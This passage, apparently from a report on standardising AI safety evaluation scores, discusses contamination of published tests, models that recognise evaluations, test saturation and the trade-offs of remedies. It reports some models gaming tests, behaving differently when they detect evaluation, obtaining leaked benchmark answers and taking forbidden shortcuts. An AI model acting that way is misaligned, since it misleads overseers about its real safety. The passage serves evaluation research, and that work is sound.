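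OpenAI also says it continually makes its tests harder and moves on from any test that models pass perfectly. The tests are mainly meant to find new failures, and a fixed test would become less useful for that. This is a good argument against freezing all testing. But a standard could fix the definition of a few scores and leave developers free to run any other tests, with new prompts whenever they want.

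The third argument, that difficult tests don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, is correct. It is a reason to name each score after what it counts, but it doesn't justify reporting the score without its error.

A voluntary standard would tend to attract the companies with the best scores, because a developer that expects to do badly has a reason to keep its own test. Even a developer with a safe model gains from a fair comparison only if its rivals also take part. In Wi-Fi 6, one device's measurement error could damage other devices' transmissions, so the whole industry had a reason to limit it. A flattering safety score mainly benefits the company that publishes it, so the pressure to adopt a common standard would have to come from buyers, insurers or governments.

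### Developers who optimise for a known test

An AI developer can train a model to do well on a known test, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A radio signal's power, by contrast, doesn't change because somebody measures it. This is the most serious difference between the two cases, and better agreement between laboratories doesn't remove it.

Suppose a model gives usable help with 20% of fraud requests. The developer trains it on the 1,000 published prompts, and its unsafe rate drops to 2% on those prompts but only to 15% on new requests of the same kind. Eight laboratories using the published prompts would all report about 2% and pass the proficiency test. To detect the problem, the organiser would need a second, secret set drawn from the same kinds of request. A gap of 13 points between the two sets would be strong evidence that the developer had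 trained on the published one.

A developer can do this without meaning to. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a public test of web research leaked onto the internet through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. A model taking the test could come across them in its search results. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and obtained the protected answers.

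### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A car needs special software to do this, but AI models can learn to do it from ordinary training.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models saved conversations from tests and from real use, and asked which were tests. It measured the chance that a model would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from recognizing almost no tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

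How well models recognise tests is also hard to measure comparably. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in ratings of real conversations depended on which model had written the conversation, and that this could change the ranking. Questions that worked well for one model could also work badly for another. Their scores measure how well a model recognises tests when asked to, not how often it does so unprompted or acts on that recognition.

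The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between detecting a test and behaving differently in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what you would expect from models pretending to be safe.

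Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference to their success rates, but telling them what the test was for changed those rates a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions, so a model may fail because it has misunderstood what the tester wants.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that found a large effect in the other direction, but calls the results very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, and in 7% with an added sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results don't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence also hinted at what the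 benchmark measured.

Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, its tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't adjust the safety scores to account for it.

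*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A Wi-Fi device can similarly send "measurement not available". A standard for safety scores should allow laboratories to do the same when they have good evidence that a score doesn't reflect normal behaviour.

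### Tests and judges that wear out

Even an honest test with secret prompts eventually becomes less useful. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2's access to tools accounts for some of the increase, but the test now has much less room to separate the best models.

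A safety test can likewise stop being useful once nearly every model passes it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* argues that Anthropic's formal tests failed to keep up with its models, and that the company then had to rely on informal judgement. The commentary also raises the question of whether passing every test for a property would show that a model has it. A standard's organiser could decide in advance when to replace a set of prompts, for example once most new models have unsafe rates below 1%.

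If a test's judge is a model on a company's servers, the company may withdraw it while the test is still in use. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models named in its own study were no longer available by August 17, 2026, so a laboratory could not have repeated the study exactly. If a standard's only approved judge disappears, nobody can produce new scores that are comparable with the old ones.

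### What the remedies cost

Testers have several ways to keep a score meaningful over time. Each of them makes something else harder.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret prompts | Training on the test | Outsiders can't check the prompts |
| Rotating sets of prompts | Leaks and tests that become too easy | New prompts and reviewers for every set |
| Frozen scorer | Judges that change or disappear | The judge may become worse at assessing newer models |
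| Version numbers | Confusion between different tests | Scores from different versions stay separate |
| Overlap period | A break between old and new scores | Laboratories run both versions |

A laboratory that tests a model through the developer's API has to send its secret prompts to the developer. The developer could promise not to keep them, or the laboratory could run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor, though this would require unusual access if the model's weights are closed. Keeping the prompts secret also doesn't stop a model from recognising the style of a test.

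Rotating the prompts limits the damage from a leak, but each new set may be slightly harder or easier. The organiser can estimate the difference with an anchor model, though the estimate has its own error. Suppose the anchor's unsafe rate is 20% on the old set and 24% on the new one, with 1,000 unrelated prompts in each. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points, so subtracting 4 points from every new score could add an error of up to 3.6 points, more than the 3-point tolerance. With 5,000 prompts in each set, the possible error would fall to 1.6 points, but somebody would have to write and review 4,000 more prompts for each rotation.

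A frozen scorer should have open weights, so that laboratories can store it and don't depend on a company to keep it running. This excludes the best closed models. An old scorer may also wrongly score new kinds of response, as OpenAI's grader did with Claude's indirect refusals. If developers have the scorer too, they can train their models to get good scores from it. Laboratories would therefore need to check its scores regularly against human verdicts on responses from the latest models.

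A standard should require version numbers for the prompts, rubric, judge and model, since they take little effort to add. They prevent mistakes such as treating HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, as the same test as the original. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, which readers shouldn't compare directly with Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the original. But if the version changes every few months, each score will be comparable with few others.

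An overlap period, in which laboratories use the old and new versions together, restores some of these comparisons. When the prompts change, this is expensive because laboratories have to run every model twice. When only the judge changes, they can rescore stored responses. If the old judge flags 200 of 1,000 responses and the new one flags 240 of the same responses, the change of 4 percentage points comes entirely from the judge. The laboratory should repeat this with several models, since the judges may disagree more about some models' responses than others. It also has to store harmful responses securely and start the comparison before the old judge becomes unavailable.

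None of these five measures solves the problem of models recognizing tests. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools, which take longer to build. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests keeping information about specific tests out of training data. The argument is still mostly conceptual, and outsiders would find it hard to check what a developer had removed. Researchers have also adjusted one model's internal activity to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers had themselves trained the model to behave differently in tests.

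The most direct check is to compare test results with real use, which OpenAI has started to track. A standard could require developers to publish the gap between the two next to the score. If a model gives usable help with 3% of test requests and 8% of similar real ones, the 5-point gap is larger than the tolerance, even if the laboratories' results agree closely. The comparison requires real conversations, which raises privacy concerns. Normally only the developer has these conversations, so an outside evaluator would have to work inside the company to confirm the gap.
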